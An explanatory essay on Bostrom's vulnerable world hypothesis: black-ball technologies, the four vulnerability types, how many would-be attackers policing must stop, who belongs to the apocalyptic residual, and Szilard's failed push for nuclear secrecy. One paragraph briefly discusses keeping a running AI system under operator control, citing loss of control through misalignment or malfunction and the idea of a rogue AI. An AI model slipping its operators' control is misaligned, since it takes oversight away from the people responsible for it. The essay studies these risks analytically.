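# Whether a dangerous technology can be contained once it is discovered, and what containment would require

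## The urn of inventions and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Containing a technology means preventing it from causing a catastrophe once people know how to make it, by limiting who can learn about it, build it or use it. Governments have tried this with nuclear weapons and dangerous germs, and have begun to try it with powerful AI models. Much of the theory comes from one philosophical paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, asked what would happen if people discovered a technology so destructive and so hard to control that ordinary institutions could not cope with it.

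Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and many have been some shade of gray, meaning moderately harmful or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default, meaning unless someone takes unusual steps to prevent it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because an invention cannot be un-invented.

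Humanity's draws from the urn have gone well so far. World population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. The inventions that destroyed civilizations came from other peoples. European ships and weapons, for example, came close to being a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. The nearest cases of self-destruction are local, such as the people of Easter Island, who on one account cut down their own forests and then suffered an environmental collapse. Bostrom attributes this record to luck rather than careful technology policy.

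### Easy nukes

His argument that we have been lucky takes a piece of nuclear history and changes one fact. On 12 September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England, read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk. According to *Leo Szilard*, a short biography from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, he realized as he crossed a London street that a chain reaction might be possible if some element gave off more than one neutron for every neutron it absorbed. Reactors and bombs both work on that principle. Later research showed that a bomb needs kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and that making either one is hard and costly.

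Szilard could not have known this in 1933. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that the energy in a nuclear explosion is surprisingly cheap. One kiloton of yield is a little over 4 trillion joules, which is on the order of $50,000 of electricity at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Real weapons cost even less, with the American B83 bomb at about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion in the same dollars, so energy was not the main expense. Nothing obvious rules out an easier route to a nuclear explosion that physicists had not found.

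Suppose anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass, and that Szilard realizes it. His first thought is to keep it secret. He can ask the physicists most likely to hit on the idea not to publish, as the real Szilard did, with partial success. But few of them will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would tell the secret to more people. Even if they all kept quiet, the secret would not last, because the discovery would take less talent as physics advanced, until any inventive science student could make it.

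So he turns to the government. With Albert Einstein's help he reaches President Roosevelt, as he did in reality. The real American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could, but Bostrom imagines one that bans nuclear physics outside a few high-security laboratories. It has to defend the ban in public without giving the reason. It closes every university physics department, and the dismissed students and professors speculate about what the danger might be. Some of them guess right, and some of those tell a colleague to show that they know. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret on principle. (The American magazine *The Progressive* did something similar in the late 1970s, when it published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy.) Laboratory staff accidentally reveal information, spies take the secret abroad, and scientists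 in other countries work it out for themselves.

A secret is harder to keep when more people hold it. If each of a thousand people has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of publishing, the chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. With five thousand people it is under 1 per cent. When the people share the same goals and differ only in their judgment of what is wise, the decision falls to whoever is most inclined to act, which Bostrom calls the "unilateralist's curse".

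The remaining option is to take away the ingredients. Civilization could not run without metal. A government could ban glassmaking and confiscate window panes, but broken pieces would remain scattered across the landscape for years. It could seize batteries and magnets, but some people would hide theirs first. Political support for these measures would probably come only after bombs had destroyed a few cities. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then destroy more. In the end state Bostrom describes, cities are abandoned, there is no electricity, and people caught with banned materials are summarily executed. Informers and police raids enforce the rules. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor to assemble another bomb. Even then, the survivors would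 remember how to make one, or their descendants would rediscover it when they resumed studying physics.

Secrecy fails because anyone can rediscover the dangerous fact, and a ban tells clever people that there is something to look for. Both problems also apply to real nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb four years after the United States used one, and Bostrom judges that without spies it would have needed only another year or two. But making a real bomb involves a choke point, meaning a scarce material, machine or service that a dangerous project needs and that someone can watch. Nine states possess nuclear weapons today, whereas in the imaginary case anyone with a window and a battery could make one.

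### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version is a conditional. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The one exception is a civilization that "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That phrase stands for a world with three features:

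1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States lack the surveillance and the means of interception to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a forbidden act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* There is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all when vital national security interests are at stake.
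3. *Diverse motivations.* There are a great many actors, both people and states, with a recognizably human spread of motives. Many of them act largely out of self-interest. A few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom uses "semi-anarchic" to describe both the lack of a world government and states' incomplete control over individuals. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, which is tolerable as long as one murderer can kill only a few people.

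Bostrom also sets a threshold for "devastation". An event counts if it does at least as much harm as killing 15 per cent of all people, or as cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu together. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction, but he chose a lower one because he wanted to ask how bad the consequences of staying in the default condition would have to be to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. Someone who distrusts government surveillance might still accept a great deal of it to prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions.

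Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because the hypothesis allows for an exception. Whether a ball is black depends partly on the society that draws it, so a society with different institutions could discover the same technology and survive.

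### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by the way in which they lead to disaster.

A *Type-1* vulnerability exists when a technology, such as easy nukes, is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to create such a vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities might well escape, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ capable of killing billions from a single release, the world would be vulnerable, since one success anywhere would be enough.

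In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a safe first strike. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, largely because of missile submarines, and this reduced the temptation to attack first. Suppose instead that navies could easily track submarines, that one nuclear blast wrecked other warheads over a much wider radius, and that nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. The side that struck first would come through relatively unscathed, and both sides would know it. Either might then attack for fear of being attacked first, even if neither wanted war. *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe's shorter restatement for general readers, adds the assumption that the weapons are easy to hide. The two sides could not then check each other's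 disarmament, so a treaty would be hard to trust.

In a *Type-2b* vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. No powerful actor is needed. The example is a more severe version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3. Drivers and electricity users would have the same reasons to burn fuel as they do now.

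The last category, *Type-0*, covers technologies with a hidden risk, whose discovery leads by default to accidental devastation. In Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analyzed this scenario put its chance at practically zero, but such analyses can contain mistakes. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American weapon designers calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. A few years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

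Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if it comes from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. If the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years of study to be sure, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would. That would be a Type-2a vulnerability, because an agreement to wait would have solved it. In a Type-0 case, even well-coordinated people would mistakenly choose to proceed.

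The table sets out, following Bostrom, whose behavior would have to change in each case and what could change it.

| Type | Example | Who has to stop | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Every member of the apocalyptic residual who could get the means, in the worst cases without a single exception | Preventive policing in every country, with pressure from outside on any state that refuses to provide it |
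| 2a | Safe first strike | A few governments or other powerful actors | Global governance able to forbid the act and inspect for compliance; policing at home does not help |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A large share of the population, though not all of it | Regulation within each state, plus a way to make every state take part |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people who believe the technology is safe, and anyone who would follow them | Caution and risk assessment before first use, provided that these lead to some further restraint |

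All four types reach the same threshold of damage, so the scheme sorts technologies by how hard they are to contain and what kind of effort that would take. A safe first strike involves perhaps two governments, whose identities are known, but no authority above them. Worse global warming involves billions of people, but dangerous emissions take time to build up, so the authorities can punish polluters after the fact and let a few get away with it. With easy nukes, nobody knows who the culprits are until they begin, and punishment afterwards is too late.

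The types can also overlap. If a germ were so lethal that one malicious release would kill billions, each state would have to police its own population with near-perfect reliability, and a single state that declined, perhaps out of respect for its citizens' privacy, would leave everyone else exposed. Containing the germ would therefore take both policing and global governance.

### How a vulnerability closes, and how a world can live with it

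A vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous capability. It closes if protective technology later makes it reasonably affordable to keep the damage to an acceptable level, or if civilization regresses so far that nobody can produce the capability any more. Regression may not be enough, since a society that had forgotten how to make nuclear weapons might still have a stockpile. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable.

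Stabilization is different. In a stabilized world the vulnerability is still open, but society has changed in a way that keeps it from ending in catastrophe. Bostrom lists four routes:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that there is no longer a large population with the usual human spread of them.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

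He does not think the first is a good general answer. Stopping all technological development would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere, which he considers unrealistic and so harmful that it would be a catastrophe in its own right. He thinks it makes more sense to restrict particular technologies. His example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make it easier to build a bomb. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that risk.

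In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom gives up on this route too early because the urn metaphor is misleading. Drawing balls blindly makes invention look random, and randomness is hard to prove. He argues that real technologies grow out of neighboring ones by steps that engineers can explain, so researchers could map the possible technologies in advance, identify the black balls and avoid developing them. He compares this to a car, which looks hopelessly complicated to its owner, though a good mechanic knows which groups of parts tend to fail.

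This complaint about the metaphor is fair, and such a map might give useful warning of technologies that take years of visible effort to build. The map seems much less useful against easy nukes. Anyone who understood the arrangement of glass, metal and battery well enough to mark it on a map would already have discovered the weapon, and the map itself would need guarding. Bostrom notes in passing that risk assessment can increase risk in this way, by producing dangerous information.

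The second route, changing motives, does little against a Type-1 vulnerability, because a handful of people whose motives stayed the same could be enough to cause the disaster. It is more promising for Type-2a, because only a few governments need to change. The possibility of a safe first strike would be far less alarming between two countries as friendly as Finland and Sweden. For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of their annual income, but destroys civilization if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of perhaps less than 1 per cent would tempt half the world, which seems consistent with how little most people give to global charity. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2 per cent to tempt half of them, this would avert only those disasters in which the private gain is between 1 and 2 per cent, because larger gains would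 still tempt half the world.

That leaves policing and global governance, and Bostrom concludes that the two together would stabilize most vulnerabilities. The policing he describes includes continuous monitoring of everyone. He doesn't judge whether the protection would justify such measures, though he doubts that the world could safely put off the decision. Treaties and institutions take years to build, and the time between a danger becoming clear and countermeasures being needed could be short. If the danger is easy to deny or too risky to explain in public, there might be no time at all.

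Bostrom is looking for a *general* ability, one that would work against whatever comes out of the urn. He considers more ordinary measures, such as keeping information from spreading, restricting materials and equipment, deterring wrongdoers, and being more careful, but rejects each as a general solution. He grants, however, that restricting materials works very well against some threats and is useless only when the ingredients are already everywhere. So the case for drastic remedies is strongest for technologies that resemble easy nukes. Whether a particular technology has a choke point, and how long it will last, is an empirical question.

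In AI safety, "containment" can also refer to the separate problem of keeping a running AI system under its operators' control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats that problem as a matter of the resources and permissions that a highly capable system has or could acquire, with misalignment or malfunction as the trigger. Those controls apply to a system and what it can reach, whereas containing a technology concerns the people who know the method and can obtain the means. A company could confine its own system perfectly without stopping a rival from building another by the same method. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) treats a rogue AI system as a special case of a wider danger and worries more about the other cases, in which an AI system that does exactly what its users ask could still speed up the discovery of destructive technologies that other people could then use.

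### The Friendly World Hypothesis

Many people who work on science and technology implicitly hold the opposite view to Bostrom's. Nielsen calls this view the Friendly World Hypothesis and defines it as the claim that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. He describes it as a very rough converse of the vulnerable world hypothesis. It is rough because a technology bound to kill a fifth of humanity, and no more, would make Bostrom's hypothesis true without making Nielsen's false. Nielsen sees the two as marking out a continuum with many positions in between.

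If the world is friendly, the sensible policy is to pursue science aggressively and restrict only the applications that turn out badly. Such a policy would ban leaded gasoline and asbestos but leave alone the basic research that led to them. Nielsen took this view for most of his life, but he now doubts that it can hold forever.

The best evidence for a friendly world is that humanity has gone ten thousand years without a self-inflicted catastrophe that meets Bostrom's threshold. If the disaster in question were extinction, this evidence would be somewhat weaker, because nobody would be left to notice that it had happened. That problem is much smaller at Bostrom's threshold, where up to 85 per cent of humanity could survive. But the record is evidence only about the technologies people have found so far, and for nearly all of that time even medium-scale destruction was very difficult.

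A related argument is that if ruin were easy, it would have happened by accident long ago. Nielsen replies that very few possibilities arise by accident. Even water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random jostling have produced only a minute fraction of them, whereas someone who understands a material can search for a dangerous arrangement on purpose.

Nielsen also describes a planet whose inhabitants would have every reason to think their world was safe. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sands are grains of magnesium thinly coated with inert oxide. Fire is unknown there. But a little oxygen and an intense spark would ignite the magnesium, which would burn hot enough to break down the surrounding carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and the fire would spread across the sands. The inhabitants would find the idea absurd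 until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and after that anyone could start the fire. He has made only basic sanity checks of the chemistry, so the planet is an illustration rather than a result. It shows that a world can be peaceful for a long time and still contain an easy way to destroy it. It also shows that the danger of a technology depends on its surroundings, since the same spark would do nothing on a planet with sands of silica.

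Neither hypothesis can be tested by experiment in the usual way. Both cover every technology that people might ever develop, which is far too many to search. They also cover combinations of technologies, because the danger of one can depend on others. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building codes. Someone could refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, in a sense, by inventing a cheap device that wiped everyone out, but even that would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. The answer is also useful only before anyone has run the test. People therefore fall back on intuition, which Nielsen finds depends heavily on their training. Physicists, chemists and biologists have seen simple rules produce shocking results, while economists mostly have not. Expertise can also mislead. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught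 physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

The evidence can only make one view more or less plausible. By 2026 Nielsen was asking how vulnerable the world is at a given time, instead of whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous harm but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups, at a much lower cost.

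## How many people must be stopped, and how reliably

If a weapon were as easy to make as Bostrom's imaginary nuclear bomb, containing it would mean stopping the people who would use it. A rough estimate of how many would get through comes from multiplying four numbers:

*expected successes = capable people × share willing × chance of success × share not intercepted*

In the worst case, everyone knows the method and can get the means, and every attempt works unless someone stops it. If one person in a million is willing to try, a world of 8 billion people produces 8,000 attempts. Police who intercept 99 per cent of them let 80 through. At 99.99 per cent, the expected number falls to 0.8, which still leaves a better than even chance of at least one success.

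To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000 attempts, the police need an interception rate of about 99.9994 per cent (the 8,000th root of 0.95), or one miss in every 156,000 attempts. This calculation ignores false alarms, which would be a serious problem for any system that watched 8 billion people.

These inputs are illustrative. The figure of one in a million comes from Bostrom, who thinks it plausible that the true share is higher but gives no data. The number of capable people depends on the technology. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) puts it at about two for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, because knowing how a bomb works is of little use without the means to build and deliver an arsenal. For a future genetic technique that could end civilization, its proxy is the roughly 180,000 people who published five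 or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. The table shows how much the answer changes.

| Capable people | Share willing | Chance that an attempt works | Expected successes with no policing | Interception needed for a 95% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 100% | 8,000 | 99.9994% |
| 8 billion | 1 in a million | 1% | 80 | 99.94% |
| 8 billion | 1 in a billion | 100% | 8 | 99.4% |
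| 1 million | 1 in a million | 100% | 1 | 95% |
| 180,000 | 1 in a million | 100% | 0.18 | 71% |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 18 | 99.7% |

The last row is there because the formula treats willingness and ability as unrelated, and they may not be. Someone who wants to destroy civilization can study for it. Sotos points out that if even one person learns the technique for that purpose and is certain to use it, the average for everyone else is irrelevant. But years of training also give colleagues time to notice that something is wrong. The capable group also grows as costs fall, so a row that is accurate today may not be in ten years.

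The table also treats the danger as a single event, but a vulnerability can stay open for decades. A 95 per cent chance of surviving each year leaves only a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten. Sotos models survival over time. If *E* people can each end civilization, and each has a yearly probability *P* of doing so, the chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*) to the power of *E* × *y*. The median survival time is then about 0.7 divided by *E* × *P*. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies this to the 180,000 researchers, with a yearly probability of one in a million each, and gets a median of 3.8 years. If the attack also requires so much money that only 2,755 people or organizations could carry it out, the median rises to 251 years. It falls to 4.2 years if just one of those 2,755 has a yearly probability of 15 per cent.

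Nobody has measured *P*, and the model assumes a weapon that never fails, so these figures are not forecasts. The model is more useful for calculating how unlikely each person must be to use such a weapon if the overall risk is to stay low. Sotos imagines hospitals that employ a million people to write custom viruses for cancer patients. If any of them could end civilization, keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years would require each person's yearly probability of doing so to be below one in a billion. He suspects that human nature makes this impossible.

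*P* includes accidents as well as malice. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is over 99 per cent. Screening them for bad intentions would not reduce that chance.

### How many successes civilization can survive

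The 99.9994 per cent figure applies only if one success is too many. This is the case in the scenario Bostrom calls "moderately easy bio-doom", where a single release of a germ can kill billions. One person with a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, but to devastate civilization they would have to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without being caught. "Easy nukes" is still a Type-1 vulnerability because hundreds of people might each destroy a city without coordinating.

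Suppose that losing 400 cities would devastate civilization. If there were 8,000 attempts and police intercepted 95 per cent of them, about 400 cities would be lost. A rate well above 95 per cent would keep civilization going, though in a terrible state. The same police force would fail completely against the germ.

A team of five would need a year to make either the germ or the small bomb in Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes." He thinks the bomb would substantially increase the threat from a well-funded terrorist organization, but he expects the germ to destroy civilization within a few years.

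If using the technology takes a team, containment is easier than the number of possible teams suggests. The 8,000 willing people could form at most 1,600 teams of five, which on its own barely changes the interception rate required. But they are scattered across the world, about one for every million people, and they have to find each other. Anyone they try to recruit might call the police. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, consider the need for a team the most reassuring fact about motive. Individuals can want to end the world for private reasons such as delusion or despair, whereas a group generally needs a shared ideology that calls for it, and few ideologies do.

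### Who belongs to the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom argues that there would be at least some people to stop, because human character varies so much that a fraction of people will do almost anything, however self-defeating. They might act from ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, mental illness or curiosity. He also expects the first attack to give more people the idea. Malicious hackers already show many of these motives, although he thinks far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would attack a computer network.

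Kallenborn and Ackerman reason in the same way but make a weaker claim. They think it almost certain that at least "a handful" of the world's 8 billion people will decide to exterminate humanity. That minimum is about one in a billion, a thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

Most violent groups don't qualify. Torres observes that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by destroying global society, and that the Islamic State needed a Middle East to rule. Kallenborn and Ackerman find three kinds of belief that could lead a group to want the end of humanity or civilization:

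- *Cathartic utopianism*, which holds that a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Most believers are content to wait for this to happen, and only those who think they have to start it themselves are dangerous.
- *Extreme environmentalism*, which puts the survival of the biosphere above that of humans. In 1989 the *Earth First! Journal* printed an appeal for research on a virus that would kill only people.
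- *Strong negative utilitarianism*, the view that reducing suffering is all that matters, which seems to imply that painlessly ending all life would be a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

The best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing thirteen people. Richard Danzig and his colleagues interviewed leading members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), and Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that work to describe how the cult's aims changed. The cult began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, but only about a dozen, all from the inner circle,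 personally carried out its crimes. Many of the others who helped probably didn't know what they were helping with. So only roughly one member in a thousand knowingly took part in the attacks, even though the cult's leader wanted to start the apocalypse.

Bostrom's other example is al-Qaeda. Both groups tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. This shows that al-Qaeda was willing to kill on a huge scale, which is enough to count it in the residual for easy nukes, but it is weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would have released a germ that killed Muslims along with everyone else. RISE, a radical environmental group, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few chosen survivors, so it had no use for a weapon that left the planet uninhabitable. The share of people willing to use a weapon therefore depends on the weapon, and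 probably shrinks as the weapon becomes less discriminating. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four related aims: killing a large part of humanity, ending civilization, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. An attacker with any of these aims could cross Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent.

More recent cases show that some people do want to end all life. In May 2025 a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people and killing only himself. Lawfare reports that he called himself a "promortalist" and spoke of "sterilizing this planet of the disease we call life". He also wanted converts, and his website included an FAQ that explained his beliefs to outsiders and answered objections, according to the extremism research network GNET (2025).

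The number of such people is much harder to estimate. In November 2026 the FBI had more than 1,474 open cases of what it calls nihilistic violent extremism, about 85 per cent more than a year earlier, the news agency IANS (2026) reported. The category is very broad, so this rate of roughly four cases per million Americans is only weak support for Bostrom's guess. PERIL's *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026) analyzes 214 incidents, 120 of which have links to online communities that trade in images of real violence. About half of those 120 involved sexual extortion, and about half involved coercing someone into self-harm. These are cruel crimes, but they don't show that the people who commit them want civilization to end. Homeland Security News Wire's *'Nihilistic Violent Extremism' Isn't a Thing* argues for dropping the term because it lumps together neo-Nazis, extortionists,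 hackers and mass shooters.

*Δολοφόνοι χωρίς αιτία* ("Killers without a cause"), on the Greek news site Zougla, summarizes a *Washington Post* analysis that gives a narrower count. Of 17 American attacks between July 2024 and December 2025 whose attackers left written explanations, six fitted a nihilist pattern. Six attackers among some 340 million people is about one in 57 million.

Counts of past attacks leave out people who would act if it were easy. Almost nobody has tried to build a weapon that could end civilization, but such a weapon has been out of reach for nearly everyone. After the Tokyo attack, several American public figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. When *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those predictions about 25 years later, nothing on that scale had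 happened. This suggests that few people have both the motive and the ability, but it is weak evidence about how many have the motive. Any estimate between one in a billion and a few in a million seems defensible for the share of people who would act if it were easy, and across that range the number of misses that the police can allow changes more than a thousandfold.

### Changing people's motives

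Bostrom doubts that shrinking the residual would help much. He estimates that halving it would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows how destructive the next black ball will be. One attacker might be enough to devastate civilization, or it might take thousands. He suggests treating each power of ten as about equally likely, so that a weapon that takes 1 to 10 attackers is about as probable as one that takes 10 to 100. If the residual has 8,000 members, all of them capable, the dangerous weapons are those that take 1 to 8,000 attackers, a range of 3.9 powers of ten. Cutting the residual to 4,000 prevents disaster only if the weapon takes between 4,000 and 8,000. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so halving the residual removes 0.3 ÷ 3.9 of the risk, or just under 8 per cent. For a range of *k* powers of ten,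 the reduction is about 0.3/*k*, or 10 per cent for three powers and 5 per cent for six.

The same arithmetic applies to policing, because the formula multiplies the share of people willing to make an attempt by the share of attempts not intercepted. Police who stop half of all attempts also remove just under 8 per cent of the risk, and police who stop 99 per cent remove only about half of it. Half-measures of any kind therefore do little to reduce the risk. Bostrom prefers policing because he thinks it could in principle become good enough to stop nearly everyone, while he can't imagine a change in motives doing the same without re-engineering human nature worldwide.

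The argument fails when the capable group is small. If 180,000 people are capable and one in a million is willing, the chance that the group includes at least one willing person is about 16 per cent. Halving the share who are willing nearly halves that chance, to about 9 per cent. Bostrom makes a similar exception for the first few years after a discovery, when only specialists in certain laboratories might be able to use it. Screening applicants to those laboratories could then allow time for other measures. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States has more strictly vetted staff who handle dangerous germs, but Bostrom notes that someone with bad intentions can look for a job in a country with laxer rules.

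Type-2b vulnerabilities depend on ordinary people. In Bostrom's example, restraining slightly more than half the world would be enough, but nearly everyone is tempted. He imagines people becoming more altruistic, so that it takes a gain of 2 per cent of income to tempt them instead of 1 per cent. This doubling would avert about 15 per cent of the disasters if the dangerous gains were spread evenly on a log scale between 1 and 100 per cent of income.

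Bostrom sees a weakness in using charitable giving to estimate how large a gain would tempt people to help destroy civilization. Many people feel more strongly about not causing harm than about doing good, so they might give up far more than 1 per cent to avoid taking part. He also allows that a small increase in benevolence could have a large indirect effect if it made people more willing to support strong institutions.

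### Does repression enlarge the residual?

Bostrom treats the residual as something to police. Ćirković objects that its membership isn't fixed, and that what turns people into members matters more. He blames totalitarianism, meaning both repressive regimes and the ideologies behind them. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. Years later she makes contact with an alien civilization and, despairing of humanity, invites it to invade.

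Ćirković claims that totalitarianism has radicalized a significant fraction of the residual. Some people absorb a regime's contempt for life, and others, like Ye, become so disillusioned that they hate humanity. He therefore worries about a vicious circle in which surveillance meant to catch the residual makes society more repressive, which then adds to the residual. He recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing the people they have damaged. He expects deradicalization to be easier than it sounds, because people who turned against a cruel regime probably had sound moral instincts to begin with.

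The mechanism is plausible, but a novel can't show how common it is. Ćirković defends his use of fiction by noting that H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war, *The World Set Free*, helped to inspire Leo Szilard. That example shows that fiction can be a source of good ideas, but someone still has to check them. Even Liu's novel contains a counterexample. Ye's chief ally, an American billionaire, turns against humanity because of what it does to other species.

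Repressive states don't seem to have produced most of the real cases. Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan, and its defeat in a 1990 election, on which it spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes, seems to have turned it towards starting the apocalypse. The Palm Springs bomber and the six nihilist attackers in the *Washington Post*'s count all acted in the United States. Al-Qaeda fits the theory better, since its founders came from authoritarian countries. However, the sample is tiny and biased towards democracies, where police and journalists publish what they find. Ćirković could also reply that Aum was a small totalitarian society. Its leader ordered the killing of a member who tried to leave, and the inner circle's shared crimes made it hard for anyone else to go. But if any coercive cult counts as totalitarianism, governments could avoid repression entirely and still face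 much of the residual.

The vicious circle matters less when the surveillance works well. A system that raised interception from 99 to 99.99 per cent would cut misses a hundredfold. The residual would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel that benefit, and Ćirković gives no evidence of growth on that scale. A system that raised interception from 50 to 75 per cent would only halve the misses, so if the resentment it caused doubled the residual, the public would lose privacy without becoming safer.

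## Nuclear weapons: knowledge that spread and materials that stayed scarce

Governments have kept nuclear weapons away from terrorists without watching every person on Earth. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or private individual has ever possessed one, although Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried. Making a bomb requires knowing how to build it and having fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the explosion. Secrecy protected the knowledge for only a few years. Governments have succeeded mainly because the material is still scarce eight decades later.

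### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard tried to restrict knowledge of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew how to produce one. After he thought of the idea in 1933, he patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes Szilard's 1935 proposal that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

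In January 1939 news reached New York that scientists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but to Fermi that meant playing down a remote possibility, and to Szilard it meant assuming the possibility was real.

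On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was likely to test whether fission releases neutrons. In the reminiscences he contributed to *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled suggesting that English, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if it did. He told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on a plan, but weeks passed without one. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard and didn't mention secrecy. The French team assumed Szilard had given up, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

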